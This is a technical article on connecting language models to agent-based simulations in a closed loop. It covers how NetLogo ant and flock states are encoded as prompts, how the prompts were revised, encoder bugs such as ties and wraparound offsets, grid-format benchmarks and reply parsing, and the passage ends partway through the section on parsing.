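# Connecting a language model to an agent-based simulation in a closed loop: state encoding, action parsing and feedback

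## The simulation, the language model and the loop between them

An agent-based simulation is a computer program in which many agents follow local rules in a shared environment. The agents repeatedly act on the environment and on one another, which produces overall patterns that nobody programmed directly. Ecologists, geographers and social scientists use such programs to study systems too complex for equations. Since 2023, researchers have also built simulations in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, makes some or all of the agents' decisions while the simulation runs. A program describes in words what an agent perceives, the LLM replies in a fixed format, and the simulation carries out the reply. This is a closed loop because each action changes the environment, and the next description reflects that change.

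Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models*, built two such loops from textbook simulations, an ant colony and a flock of birds, and published the prompts and code. Both simulations are old, small and well understood, so readers can easily see what the LLM replaced.

### Agents, ticks and emergent patterns

Each agent in a simulation has its own state, such as its position, the direction it faces and whether it is carrying anything, and rules for sensing its surroundings and acting on them. Time advances in steps, or ticks. During each tick, a scheduler chooses which agent acts next and activates it, and any environmental processes also run. A pattern is emergent when it appears in the system as a whole but is not written into any agent's rules. Modellers can build these simulations in NetLogo, a platform with its own programming language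 and a library of ready-made models, or in Mesa, a Python framework.

Uri Wilensky's 1997 NetLogo model *Ants* places a nest in the middle of a grid with three piles of food around it. The code is public on Modeling Commons, a site for sharing NetLogo models. On each tick, an ant without food checks the patch (grid square) beneath it. If the patch has food, the ant picks up one unit and turns around. If the patch has no food but holds between 0.05 and 2 units of pheromone, the ant compares the pheromone one step ahead with that at 45 degrees to its left and right, and turns toward the strongest.

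An ant carrying food follows a different smell, a fixed "nest scent" that equals 200 minus the patch's distance from the centre, so climbing the scent leads the ant home. On the way it adds 60 units of pheromone to each patch it crosses. In the nest it drops the food and turns round again. Every ant, with or without food, then turns by a random amount, at most 39 degrees either way, and moves forward one step. After all the ants have moved, the pheromone spreads to neighbouring patches, part of it evaporates, and the tick ends.

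Trails form between the nest and the food, and the colony generally works through the piles from nearest to farthest, although the ants have no instructions to do either. The order results from evaporation. A long trail has more time to fade before another ant renews it, so a distant pile needs more ants to sustain its trail. Once the near pile is empty, its trail disappears, which frees the ants that were following it.

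The bird simulation comes from computer animation. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, Reynolds (1987) set out to animate a flock without drawing every bird's path. He gave each simulated bird three rules, in descending order of precedence: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their velocity, and stay close to them. Each bird reacts only to its neighbours. An earlier version instead pulled every bird toward the centre of the entire flock, which made a widely scattered flock converge on one point all at once.

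NetLogo's *Flocking* is a simplified model related to Reynolds' program, with the urges renamed separation, alignment and cohesion. A bird turns away from any neighbour that is too close. Otherwise, it turns toward the heading of nearby birds and toward the birds themselves. Each of the three turns has a maximum angle. All birds fly at the same constant speed, so only their headings change. The model uses random numbers only for the birds' starting positions, so the same start always leads to the same flight.

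### What a language model does when a program calls it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. The software around it converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature governs the draw. If token *k* has the score *z*ₖ and the temperature is *T*, then the probability of *k* is

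exp(*z*ₖ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

A high temperature evens out the token probabilities. As *T* approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring token. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues set the temperature to 0.0 so that the same surroundings would produce the same action, though they warn that their model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could still occasionally break the rules in the prompt. A low temperature makes replies repeatable, but they can still be wrong.

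The program sends its text in two parts, a system prompt with standing instructions and a user prompt with the case at hand. For the ants, the system prompt contains the task, the rules and the reply format, and the user prompt describes one ant's surroundings at one tick. *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world whose agents have limited energy and lifespans, makes the same division, with one system prompt for all agents and a separate description of each agent's local state.

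The ants' calls are also stateless. The LLM receives no record of earlier ticks, so the current prompt must include everything relevant to an ant's next move. *TerraLingua* instead gives each agent its own memory from the previous step.

### Four functions

Let *s* be the complete state of the simulation at some moment, including every ant, patch and unit of pheromone. Four functions then take one agent through the loop.

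- *o* = encode(*s*). The encoder, a piece of ordinary code, selects what this agent can perceive and writes it out as the text of a prompt, *o*.
- *y* ~ *p*(· | *o*). The LLM produces a reply, *y*. The tilde means "drawn from": the model defines a probability for every possible reply to *o*, and the software samples one.
- *a* = parse(*y*). The parser, also ordinary code, turns the text of the reply into an action, *a*, in values that the simulation can execute.
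- *s*′ = step(*s*, *a*). The simulation carries out the action and arrives at a new state, *s*′, from which the encoder starts again.

With many agents, the first three functions run for each agent that the LLM steers. The fourth also covers changes that no agent chose, such as evaporation, and may add its own randomness, like the random turns of the rule-following ants. The encoder also determines what each agent knows about its surroundings. Reynolds' early flock misbehaved because each bird had information about all the others, and an encoder that described the whole map to every ant would also produce a different model, however well the description was worded.

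*Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formalism to train an LLM agent to operate a mobile phone. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. A deterministic parser then extracts the command from the reply. The paper treats the two separately because a reply may also contain reasoning or formatting, and only the command affects the phone. Its encoder takes in the whole history of observations and actions, shortened to fit. The ants' encoder is a special case that keeps only the present.

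The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and an observation function that determines what the agent sees. The definition also includes a reward, a number that scores each action and can be used to train the agent. The ant and bird loops have no reward. The LLM does not change between an ant's first tick and its thousandth, and the only feedback is the change in the simulated world.

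Jimenez-Romero and colleagues print an example of one ant's tick. The ant is in the nest, carrying nothing. There is no food where it stands, it senses no pheromone, and the nest scent is strongest straight ahead. The encoder puts these facts into five short lines, which NetLogo's Python extension sends to GPT-4o with the standing instructions. GPT-4o returns a record with five entries: move forward, yes; rotate, none; pick up food, no; drop pheromone, no; drop food, no. The parser converts the record into NetLogo's own data format, and NetLogo moves the ant forward without dropping pheromone. On the ant's next turn, the encoder describes its new location.

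The reply breaks the instructions in the system prompt, under which an ant with no food and no pheromone should move away from the nest and rotate randomly. This ant does not rotate, and because the scent gets stronger toward the centre of the nest, moving straight ahead takes it further in. A format check would not catch the mistake, because every entry has a permitted value. The harm is probably small, as an ant that keeps walking will cross the nest and come out on the far side. The exchange is only an illustration, so it does not show how often GPT-4o replied this way.

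### Deciding at every tick, once at the start, or before the simulation exists

An open-loop design would call the LLM once, at tick 0, for a complete list of moves, and the simulation would execute the list whatever happened. Ants cannot forage this way, because the trail an ant should follow at tick 300 does not exist at tick 0, and its route depends on other ants. Reynolds objected on similar grounds to scripting the path of each bird, which would be tedious and would make it hard to prevent collisions or edit a change of course. When he needed a flock to go somewhere on cue, he scripted a moving target and let each bird react to its neighbours along the way.

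A loop can also be closed for one quantity and open for another. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) describes an epidemic simulation by Williams and colleagues in which the program asks each agent at the start of every time step whether it wants to stay at home. An agent that goes out meets five others and may catch or pass on the infection. When the prompts reported an agent's own health, many agents with fever and cough stayed in, and the epidemic slowed. When the prompts also reported the community's cases, agents isolated whenever there were many new cases, and the curve flattened. The infections were part of the state in both versions, but the case numbers could affect decisions only when the encoder included them in the prompts.

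*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the same cycle in industry, where LLM agents receive a snapshot of a simulated process, issue a control command, and then receive the resulting snapshot.

A modeller can also use an LLM without a loop, by having it write the simulation's rules as code before the first tick. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues take the distinction between these two uses from work on robot swarms by Strobel and colleagues, who describe an indirect integration, where an LLM generates and validates the robots' control program, and a direct one, where each robot has its own LLM while it operates. *A Dual-LLM Supervised Workflow for Replicating Agent-based Models* (2026) fits the indirect approach because it uses LLMs to help replicate NetLogo models in Mesa.

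Once such code exists, anyone can read, test and rerun it without calling an LLM again. But most of the early published work put the LLM inside the agents. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025), a review of 22 papers from a single database, found that 20 used LLMs in implementing the model, mainly to power agents' reasoning, decisions or communication. Only one focused on generating NetLogo code. The review searched for papers in March 2025, before coding agents became as capable as they are now, so the balance may have shifted.

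### From Smallville to Mesa-LLM

The idea became widely known in April 2023 with *Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, which placed 25 LLM-driven characters in a video-game town called Smallville. The program recorded each character's experiences, retrieved a few relevant ones for each decision, and used a reflection step to draw more general conclusions from the record. The evaluation tested whether the characters behaved believably, a looser standard than matching a known pattern. Researchers were proposing platforms with thousands to millions of LLM agents by 2025, according to *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026).

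In December 2023, *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* introduced a software library, Concordia, and a name for the genre, the generative agent-based model. In Concordia, a "game master" does the job of `step` by checking whether an agent's action is physically plausible and describing its effects. The NetLogo models need no game master because their actions come from a short fixed list that existing code executes.

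The 2025 toolchain by Jimenez-Romero and colleagues is appealing largely because it keeps a standard platform and a standard model and replaces only the agents' decisions. They also ran hybrid populations of LLM-steered and rule-following animals, including a flock in which the LLM steered five of the 30 birds. Tuoti (2026) published a NetLogo model that also connects to the LLM through a Python bridge. Its agents adjust the sizes of their herds by −1, 0 or +1, and their prompts add a rolling memory and messages from other agents.

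The Mesa-LLM package now provides this loop for Mesa. According to Mesa-LLM's *Overview*, the package leaves Mesa's scheduling, spaces and clock unchanged and adds a type of agent that delegates its decisions to an LLM. When the scheduler activates such an agent, its step procedure passes a prompt and an observation to a reasoning component, which returns a plan. Memory is optional, as are tools, which are functions that the program runs when the LLM requests them. Project Mesa's *All modules for which code is available* lists three reasoning strategies, several kinds of memory and a module for stepping agents in parallel.

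Installing Mesa-LLM does not by itself close the loop. In its first tutorial, the agent observes only the number of the current step. In the sample output, the agent decides to move one step in a random direction but stays in place, because the tutorial does not execute actions, which only later tutorials do. The software is also new. Version 0.0.2 was released on PyPI, the Python package index, in May 2025 and version 0.3.2 in April 2026, and its functionality may still change significantly, according to the package page.

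Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, made a much smaller change to a Mesa model. They started from Schelling's segregation model, in which agents of two groups live on a grid and an agent moves to a random empty cell if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even modest preferences of this kind can produce segregated neighbourhoods. One of the roughly 320 agents used an LLM, but only to read descriptions of its neighbours and count how many were similar to it and how many were different. The agent then moved or stayed according to Schelling's rule.

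*SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for social simulation, also runs Schelling's model with LLM decisions, along with Sugarscape, an economy of foraging agents in which wealth grows unequal. It compares the results with the rule-based originals. Its designers expected close agreement overall. They expected the widest gaps where the original is deterministic or the actions are continuous, and both are true of NetLogo's flocking model.

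### What modellers gain and what they give up

Language models appeal to modellers because they allow behaviour to be described in words. A rule-based agent does only what its rules specify, and for many social situations nobody can list every condition in advance. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* gives the example of simulated travellers. A conventional traveller follows a fixed objective, such as minimising distance, whereas an LLM-driven one may walk through a park because the weather is nice. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* adds that LLMs may capture social norms and tacit knowledge that are hard to write as rules.

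The ant colony is an odd showcase for that promise, because its final prompt specifies when to follow pheromone, when to follow nest scent and when to wander, which is roughly what Wilensky's code already did in a few dozen lines. The flock is a better test, because its prompt names the three principles and leaves the LLM to work out the turn. But the flock's result is harder to interpret. The motion of Reynolds' birds came from the rules he had written, whereas an LLM has presumably been trained on many accounts of flocking, which could also shape how its birds move.

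A modeller can inspect explicit rules, change one and see what follows. In the sustainability game of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), rule-based agents follow explicit numerical preferences for production and attack, so the researchers can trace behaviour back to those numbers and use that behaviour as a benchmark for interpreting the LLM agents. Blando and colleagues count semantic errors, random variation, sensitivity to wording and failed tool calls among the new risks of putting an LLM in the loop, and they point out that one agent's failure may affect the whole system.

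LLM calls also cost money. The runs by Jimenez-Romero and colleagues have ten ants and last 1,000 ticks, so each run needs about 10,000 calls if the simulation calls the model for every ant at every tick. The original NetLogo rules need none. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues suggest that a smaller, fine-tuned model on the modeller's own machine could reduce both the cost and the waiting time. Blando and colleagues ran their models locally, partly to measure the overhead and partly so that a remote service could not change in the middle of an experiment.

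## Turning the simulation's state into a prompt

In *Ants GPT* (Jimenez Romero, 2025), GPT-4o steers an ant colony but receives only a few lines of text about one ant. Anything the encoder omits or garbles cannot influence the decision, however good the model is. The paper includes the whole encoder as NetLogo and Python code, short enough to follow line by line.

### From nine readings to five items of text

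Just before an LLM-steered ant acts, NetLogo takes nine readings. Three are pheromone concentrations one step away, directly ahead and at 45 degrees to the left and right. Three are nest scent in the same directions, two steps away. The other three are whether the ant is in the nest, how much food is on its patch, and whether it is carrying any. A scent reading from beyond the edge of the world counts as zero.

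NetLogo then trims the pheromone. Anything above 5.0 becomes 5.0, and anything below 0.001 becomes 0. Nest scent has no such limits. After rounding all six scent values to two decimals, NetLogo passes the readings to a Python function, which compares the scents and replaces them with words:

- For pheromone, it writes "Left" if the left reading is larger than both others, and "Right" if the right reading is. Failing that, it writes "Front" if the front reading is above zero and at least as large as one of the side readings. If none of these conditions holds, it writes "None".
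- For nest scent, the tests for "Left" and "Right" are the same, and everything else becomes "Front".

The finished user prompt has five items: the direction of the highest pheromone concentration, whether the ant is at the nest, the direction of the stronger nest scent, the food at the ant's location, and whether the ant is carrying food. Only the food at its location is still a number. The two yes-or-no items are written as "True" or "False", each with a short sentence in brackets that restates it in plain English.

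This leaves at most 144 possible prompts (4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3), because pheromone has four values, nest scent three, the two flags two each, and a patch holds zero, one or two units of food. A run makes thousands of calls, so GPT-4o receives the same texts repeatedly. At a temperature of zero, the LLM works much like a lookup table with 144 rows, apart from any inconsistency the hosted model adds.

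The encoder also changes what the ants can sense. Wilensky's ants respond only to pheromone between 0.05 and 2 units, and the NetLogo documentation explains that the lower limit keeps them from being infinitely sensitive. The encoder applies neither limit. An LLM-steered ant gets a pheromone direction even on a fresh trail, where a single deposit adds 60 units. It also gets one from concentrations as low as about 0.005, the smallest that survive the rounding, so the cut-off at 0.001 has no effect. Differences in behaviour between the two kinds of ant may therefore come from their senses as well as from how they decide.

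### Nine versions of the ant prompt

Jimenez-Romero and colleagues developed this encoder by trial and error over nine versions, each time watching the colony and changing whatever seemed to cause the worst behaviour. Some of the changes came from GPT-4o's comments on ambiguous wording. For each version, they published a description of how the ants moved but no food totals, and each version kept the earlier additions. The record is good evidence of what went wrong, but it is hard to tell from it how much any one change helped.

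The first version of the prompt told GPT-4o only to find food, mark the path with pheromone and use the nest scent to get home. The researchers kept it short to see whether the model's general knowledge of ants would be enough. It was not, and no organised foraging appeared. Ants sometimes moved away from the stronger scent, released pheromone at odd moments or wandered.

In the second version, an instruction gave nest scent priority over pheromone for ants carrying food. Those ants improved somewhat but still showed conflicting behaviour where the two scents were similarly strong. Ants without food had no instructions for their situation and turned aimlessly near the nest.

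The third version added the sentences in brackets because some ants had failed to pick up food they were standing on, or to drop it in the nest, and the researchers suspected that GPT-4o was overlooking the ant's status. They acknowledge that following "True" with "You are currently carrying food" is redundant, but the ants then picked up and dropped food correctly. An LLM has to connect a bare "True" with its label and then with a rule several sentences away, and the repetition probably makes that easier.

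The fourth version told ants without food to follow the highest pheromone concentration. They found food more often where trails existed, but they still followed gradients unreliably.

Earlier versions of the prompt gave the scent readings as quantities. The fifth version replaced them with directions, such as "Front" for pheromone and "Left" for nest scent, which improved gradient-following more than any previous change. Ants now moved consistently toward the stronger cue. GPT-4o can tell which of three numbers is largest, but with the earlier prompts it had to do so twice, match each result to a direction, decide which scent mattered and fill in five fields, and the final prompt limits the whole reply to 45 tokens. Three lines of Python make the same comparison without error. The change discards information, since a faint trail and a strong one now produce the same word, but an ant that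 only follows the strongest scent does not need to tell them apart.

The sixth version told ants to release pheromone at food sources and while carrying food, which strengthened the trails and helped other ants find the piles. The seventh added the word "only": ants should use nest scent to navigate home *only* when carrying food. Before this change, GPT-4o had sometimes made ants without food follow the scent back to the nest for no reason. An instruction such as "use the nest scent when carrying food" leaves open what to do otherwise, unlike code under an "if", which does not run when the condition is false.

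The last problem was exploration. The eighth version of the prompt told ants with no food and no pheromone to move away from the nest and rotate randomly. They ventured further, but their turns near the nest remained biased. This may be because ants searching close to the nest all receive one of a handful of texts. The researchers had set the model's temperature to zero to make its output repeatable, so it tends to give the same reply to the same text instead of varying the turns.

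The ninth version solved this by making "random" one of the permitted values for rotation. GPT-4o now decides only that the turn should be random, and NetLogo draws a number from 0 to 9, turning the ant right if the number is above 4 and left otherwise. The ants searched a wider area and found food sooner. The modeller sets the seed for NetLogo's random numbers, so the draws can also repeat exactly from run to run.

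### When the readings tie

Suppose the pheromone reading is 3 on the left, 1 in front and 3 on the right. The left and right readings are equal, so the encoder writes neither "Left" nor "Right". The front reading is above zero but smaller than both sides, so the encoder doesn't write "Front" either. It writes "None", even though the ant has strong pheromone on both sides. If the ant is not carrying food, the system prompt then directs it to leave the nest area and turn at random.

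The coded rule does better. It first checks whether either side is stronger than the front. If so, the ant turns right when the right is stronger than the left, and otherwise turns left. With readings of 3 on the left, 1 in front and 3 on the right, it turns left. The choice of side is arbitrary, but the ant ends up facing pheromone.

The cap at 5.0 creates exact ties between different readings, and one deposit is twelve times the cap. A left reading of 40 and a right reading of 6 both become 5.0, and if the front reading is lower, the prompt again contains "None". The cap can also hide a difference between side and front, so an ant with 40 units to its left and 6 ahead gets "Front".

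Nest scent has a different fault, which is that the prompt can give the direction away from the nest as the way home. Take an ant carrying food, ten patches east of the nest's centre and facing due east. Two steps ahead, 12 patches from the centre, the nest scent is 188.00 (200 minus the distance). The patches to the left and right are slightly closer to the nest, and both read 188.95. Because these readings tie, the "Left" and "Right" tests both fail, and the prompt defaults to "Front". An ant that obeys will keep walking outward, possibly into the same tie on the next tick.

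Given those three readings, the coded rule turns the ant left, and further turns bring it around. Coded ants read the scent one step ahead instead of two, so their readings can differ from those of an LLM-steered ant at the same spot. They are also less likely to have the problem, because they turn around as soon as they pick up food. The published code does not turn an LLM-steered ant when it picks up food, so the ant tends to start its trip home facing away from the nest.

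| Left, front, right | Encoder writes | Coded rule, given these readings |
|---|---|---|
| Pheromone 0, 0, 0 | None | no turn |
| Pheromone 3, 1, 3 | None | turn left |
| Pheromone 40, 1, 6 | None | turn left |
| Pheromone 40, 6, 3 | Front | turn left |
| Nest scent 188.95, 188.00, 188.95 | Front | turn left |

How often these cases occur depends on the evaporation and diffusion settings and on where the ants are. They did not seriously impair foraging, since the LLM-steered ants collected about 85 units of food in 1,000 ticks, as many as the coded ones. But the same nest-scent fault also affects searching ants. An ant walking straight out from the nest, as the eighth version intends, can receive a prompt that places the nest in front of it, and "move away from the nest" then becomes an instruction to turn back. The Python function compares pheromone and nest scent separately, and an extra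 branch in each comparison would handle ties between left and right when both are stronger than the front. It would not help the ant with 40 units to its left and 6 ahead, whose readings become equal only because of the cap, so the cap would also have to be raised or removed.

### Two states, one text

The ties are examples of a more general fault, which robotics researchers call perceptual aliasing. If two states of the simulation, *s*₁ and *s*₂, differ but encode(*s*₁) = encode(*s*₂) = *o*, then the LLM's distribution of replies, *p*(· | *o*), is the same for both, and no LLM, however large, can tell them apart. Suppose the two states call for different actions, and *s*₁ accounts for a share *q* of the occasions on which this text appears and *s*₂ for the rest. Then the highest success rate any model can reach on that text is the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*. For example, if 90 of every 100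 prompts reading "None" come from bare ground and ten from ties, the best policy is to wander every time, which fails in the ten ties. To fix this, either the encoder has to distinguish the states, or the prompt has to include something from earlier ticks that does.

Every encoder merges states. The fifth version of the ant prompt merged thousands of combinations of readings into a few words and improved the foraging, because ants in the merged states needed the same action. Merging is a problem when one text covers states that need different actions. For the ants, a modeller could check for this without calling the LLM by running the colony on the coded rules, recording the text that the encoder would have produced at each step, and looking for texts under which the coded ants took different actions. There are at most 144 texts, so the list would be short enough to read.

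An LLM can also receive the relevant information and fail to act on it. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) tested whether models internally represent a map described in the prompt. The map had 25 cells, each free, blocked or not yet revealed. A linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt recovered 96 to 98 per cent of the cells, and the entire map in 72 to 80 per cent of cases, across three models. Guessing the most common label for each position recovered about 61 per cent of cells and never a whole map. If a model represents the map this accurately and still chooses badly, rewriting the map in the prompt will probably help little.

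### What a bird's prompt contains

*Flocking GPT* (Jimenez Romero, 2025) leaves most of the processing to the LLM. In the published code, the prompt gives the bird's own heading and four settings: the largest permitted turn for separation, for alignment and for cohesion, and the minimum distance between birds. It then lists the *x* value, *y* value and heading in degrees of every bird within the vision radius, all rounded to two decimals. If there are none, the prompt contains the phrase "no neighbors in vision radius" instead. The code creates 50 birds, so the list can have up to 49 entries.

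The *x* and *y* values are the neighbour's coordinates minus the bird's own. The prompt includes no explanation of this, so GPT-4o has to infer it, presumably from the absence of the bird's own position.

To decide whether a neighbour is too close, the model then has to compute a distance from each pair of offsets. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues write that they supply distances as decimal numbers, but the published encoder supplies only the offsets. To align with the flock, the model also has to average angles, and an ordinary average can be wrong. According to a comment in the coded birds' procedure, the average of headings 1 and 359 should be 0, not 180. The coded birds use trigonometry to avoid this error. Most of the later revisions to the flock's prompt concern this arithmetic.

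The ants' encoder, by contrast, does the comparisons in code and has the LLM choose among labelled options. The difference is deliberate, because the flock simulation was meant to test whether GPT-4o could apply flocking principles from its own knowledge. But leaving the calculations to the LLM makes failures harder to diagnose, because when a bird flies off in a strange direction, the LLM may have misunderstood flocking or made a trigonometry error.

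The neighbour list also has the opposite problem to the ants' ties, since one state can produce many texts. NetLogo visits a group of agents in random order, so "neighbor_1" can be any bird in range and the list's order can change even when the surroundings don't. The model may then choose different actions in the same surroundings, even at a temperature of zero. Sorting the neighbours by distance would make the order consistent. The listing includes an unused procedure meant to keep only the closest eight, but after sorting the neighbours it picks eight at random.

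### Neighbours across the edge

A NetLogo world can be a box with walls, or it can wrap, so that a bird leaving on the right reappears on the left. According to the documentation of NetLogo's *set-topology* command, a world that wraps in both directions is a torus. Modellers normally choose the setting with checkboxes outside the code, and the flock's listing does not set it. The ant code tests whether an ant can move forward and turns it around at a wall, but the bird code has no such test. In a box, birds flying straight on would pile up against the walls, so the flock's world probably wraps.

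If the simulated world wraps at its edges, the encoder gives the wrong offsets for neighbours across an edge. It finds neighbours with a NetLogo command that measures distance by the shorter route, across the edge if necessary, according to the dictionary entry quoted in *Question*, a thread on a NetLogo users' forum (Tamillow, 2021). But it calculates their offsets by subtracting coordinates, which ignores wrapping. In a world 71 patches wide, with *x* running from −35.5 to 35.5, a bird at *x* = 35 has a neighbour one step to its east at *x* = −35. The command finds this neighbour, but the encoder writes its offset as −70. GPT-4o therefore receives a position 70 patches to the west, which is too far away to trigger separation and gives it a strong reason to turn west. The coded birds in the same flock turn correctly because they use NetLogo's own direction command, which follows the shorter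 route.

With a vision radius of 5 in that world, about a quarter of all positions lie close enough to an edge for this to happen. The error would go away if the encoder shifted each offset by whole widths of the world until it fell between minus half the width and plus half the width:

Δ*x*′ = ((Δ*x* + *W*/2) mod *W*) − *W*/2,

where *W* is the width. For −70 and a width of 71, this gives 1.

Jimenez-Romero and colleagues found that the LLM-steered birds kept to the outskirts of flocks and had fewer close neighbours than the coded birds. They suggest that the birds behave conservatively, or that GPT-4o represents distance differently from the simulation. False offsets at the edges could also explain at least some of the erratic headings, and are much easier to check.

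Coded models also have edge errors. A user of *Artificial Anasazi 1.1.0*, a NetLogo model of farming settlements, reported that during droughts the simulated households treated fields at the bottom of the map as close to water at the top, because the model's world wrapped around, unlike the real valley. Switching the wrapping off made the set-up crash. That bug was visible in the code, whereas an LLM that receives an offset of −70 will usually produce a plausible heading with nothing to mark it as a mistake.

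### Grids, coordinates and prose

An encoder can also give the agent a small map. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SwarmBench, a set of tasks on a two-dimensional grid in which a separate LLM instance controls each agent. An agent sees a window of *k* by *k* cells centred on itself, normally 5 by 5. Y marks the agent itself, W a wall, B a pushable block, a full stop empty ground, and an asterisk anything off the map, while the other agents appear as numbers. Row and column labels give the global coordinates. The rest of the prompt contains the agent's coordinates, its status, the last few rounds of views and actions, and short anonymous messages from nearby agents. Because coordinates and agents are both shown as numbers, the legend includes a warning not to mistake a row or column number for an agent.

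The researchers ran 13 models on five tasks, five times each, without examples or task-specific training. In pursuit, agents surround a faster prey. In synchronization, they switch a light on and off together. In foraging, they carry food to a nest. In flocking, they arrange themselves into a given shape, and in transport, they push a block out of an exit and escape. The scores below are averages, and each task has its own scale.

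| Model | Pursuit | Synchronization | Foraging | Flocking | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 9.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 5.6 | 0 |

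No model led on every task, and only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored at all on transport. Five runs is few for results this variable. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 12.6 on synchronization, with a standard deviation of 9.6. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would very likely do better.

In SwarmBench, GPT-4o, which also controlled the ants, delivered fewer than two items of food per run. The two settings differ too much for a fair comparison, because SwarmBench has walls, no pheromone trails and only 100 rounds. Still, its agents had to plan a route from a map, whereas the ants' prompt gave the direction of the strongest scent and a rule for responding to it. Much of the ants' competence probably came from the encoder and the rules.

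Ruan and colleagues also varied the size of the window. Enlarging it from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 generally helped, but going to 7 by 7 added little and slightly lowered the score on transport. They suggest that a larger map makes it harder to pick out the few cells that matter. They also trained a classifier to predict each agent's next action from what that agent had seen and heard. On several tasks the messages predicted the action better than the map did, although their content was only weakly related to the team's success.

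Window size changes how much information an agent gets. *From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) tested whether the format of the text matters when the facts stay the same. An LLM had to move an agent to a goal on a 5-by-5 grid without obstacles, choosing one of four directions at each step. Martorell wrote the same state in six ways. Two gave coordinates, as JSON or in chess notation, two drew the grid, with symbols or words, and two described it in prose. Six Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 to 90 billion parameters, each made 100 attempts per format.

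Coordinates worked best at every model size. With JSON coordinates, the 90-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 98 per cent of trials. The 8-billion-parameter model reached it in 66 per cent with JSON and only 30 per cent with the symbol grid, its best format without coordinates. The two smallest models stayed near chance, at about 10 per cent, in every format except JSON. The two largest exceeded 74 per cent in all six formats, so the choice of format mattered most for mid-sized models. This is particularly relevant to modellers who want to replace GPT-4o with a small model on their own machine, as Jimenez-Romero and colleagues suggest.

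Martorell also examined the activations of the 8-billion-parameter model. A readout could recover the grid's layout from them in every format, but a readout trained on one format mostly failed on the others, with partial success between similar formats. The model therefore represented the same grid in largely different ways depending on the format, although Martorell found some individual units that tracked the agent's position across formats.

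The ranking does not hold for every task. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) used Llama 3 70B to suggest actions to a separate learning agent in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows instructions. It compared four encodings, including prose, a character grid and a list of objects with their coordinates. The character grid was the most consistent and reliable.

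The two results can be reconciled. On Martorell's empty grid, the right move follows from subtracting one pair of coordinates from another, which is easy with JSON and harder with a drawing. When a scene contains several kinds of object, their arrangement matters, and a drawing shows it directly, whereas a model has to infer it from a list. The model in the other study was also large, and Martorell's large models worked well with every format. The sensible choice of format seems to depend on which calculation the next action needs. The fifth version of the ant prompt fits that pattern because it included the result of the calculation.

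Obstacles can also be written as program code, such as a list of blocked coordinates. *Navigating Motion Agents in Dynamic and Cluttered Environments through LLM Reasoning* (2025) proposes this as a concise alternative to a grid. The paper favours text over images because an image includes colours and textures irrelevant to the route. That argument is reasonable for a simulation like NetLogo's, where the program already holds exact values for everything and the LLM would have to read them back from an image. It is weaker for a robot, whose information starts out as camera images.

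An LLM can infer things from an encoding that the modeller did not intend. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) presented one branching maze to Qwen2.5-72B in six text formats and shuffled the numbers of its 15 junctions so that the model could not infer the layout from them. In the flock's prompt, an LLM could easily take "neighbor_1" for the nearest bird, although the number means nothing. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) rules out faulty sensing as the reason an agent gets stuck in a dead end. Its agents explore walled grids of 19 by 21 characters through a 5-by-5 window, but they always receive their true coordinates and their moves have no random effects.

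## Turning the model's reply into actions

GPT-4o answers an ant's prompt with text, which the parser has to turn into values that NetLogo can execute. Whether the ant then does the right thing depends on whether the reply is well-formed, valid and correct. A reply is well-formed if the program can read it, for example as JSON, a text format for records made up of keys and values. A missing quotation mark makes a JSON reply malformed. A well-formed reply is valid if it also fits the schema, which lists the keys, types and permitted values. A reply that sets "rotate" to "sideways" is invalid because the ants' prompt permits only "left", "right", "none" and "random". A reply is correct if it gives the right action for the ant's current state. A reply that sends an ant with food away from its nest can be valid and still be wrong.

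Modellers have five common ways to get a reply that a program can read. They can ask for a format in the prompt, repair the text afterwards, switch on a provider's JSON mode, have software enforce a schema while the model writes, or define functions for the model to call. The guarantees get stronger roughly in that order, but none of these methods ensures that the content of the reply is correct.

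### Asking in the prompt

Jimenez-Romero and colleagues request a format in the prompt and then repair the model's replies. The ants' prompt specifies a Python dictionary with five keys and lists the permitted values for each. The birds' prompt specifies JSON with two keys, "rationale" and "new-heading". The published calls to the model set a token limit, a time limit and a temperature, but don't restrict the format of the reply.

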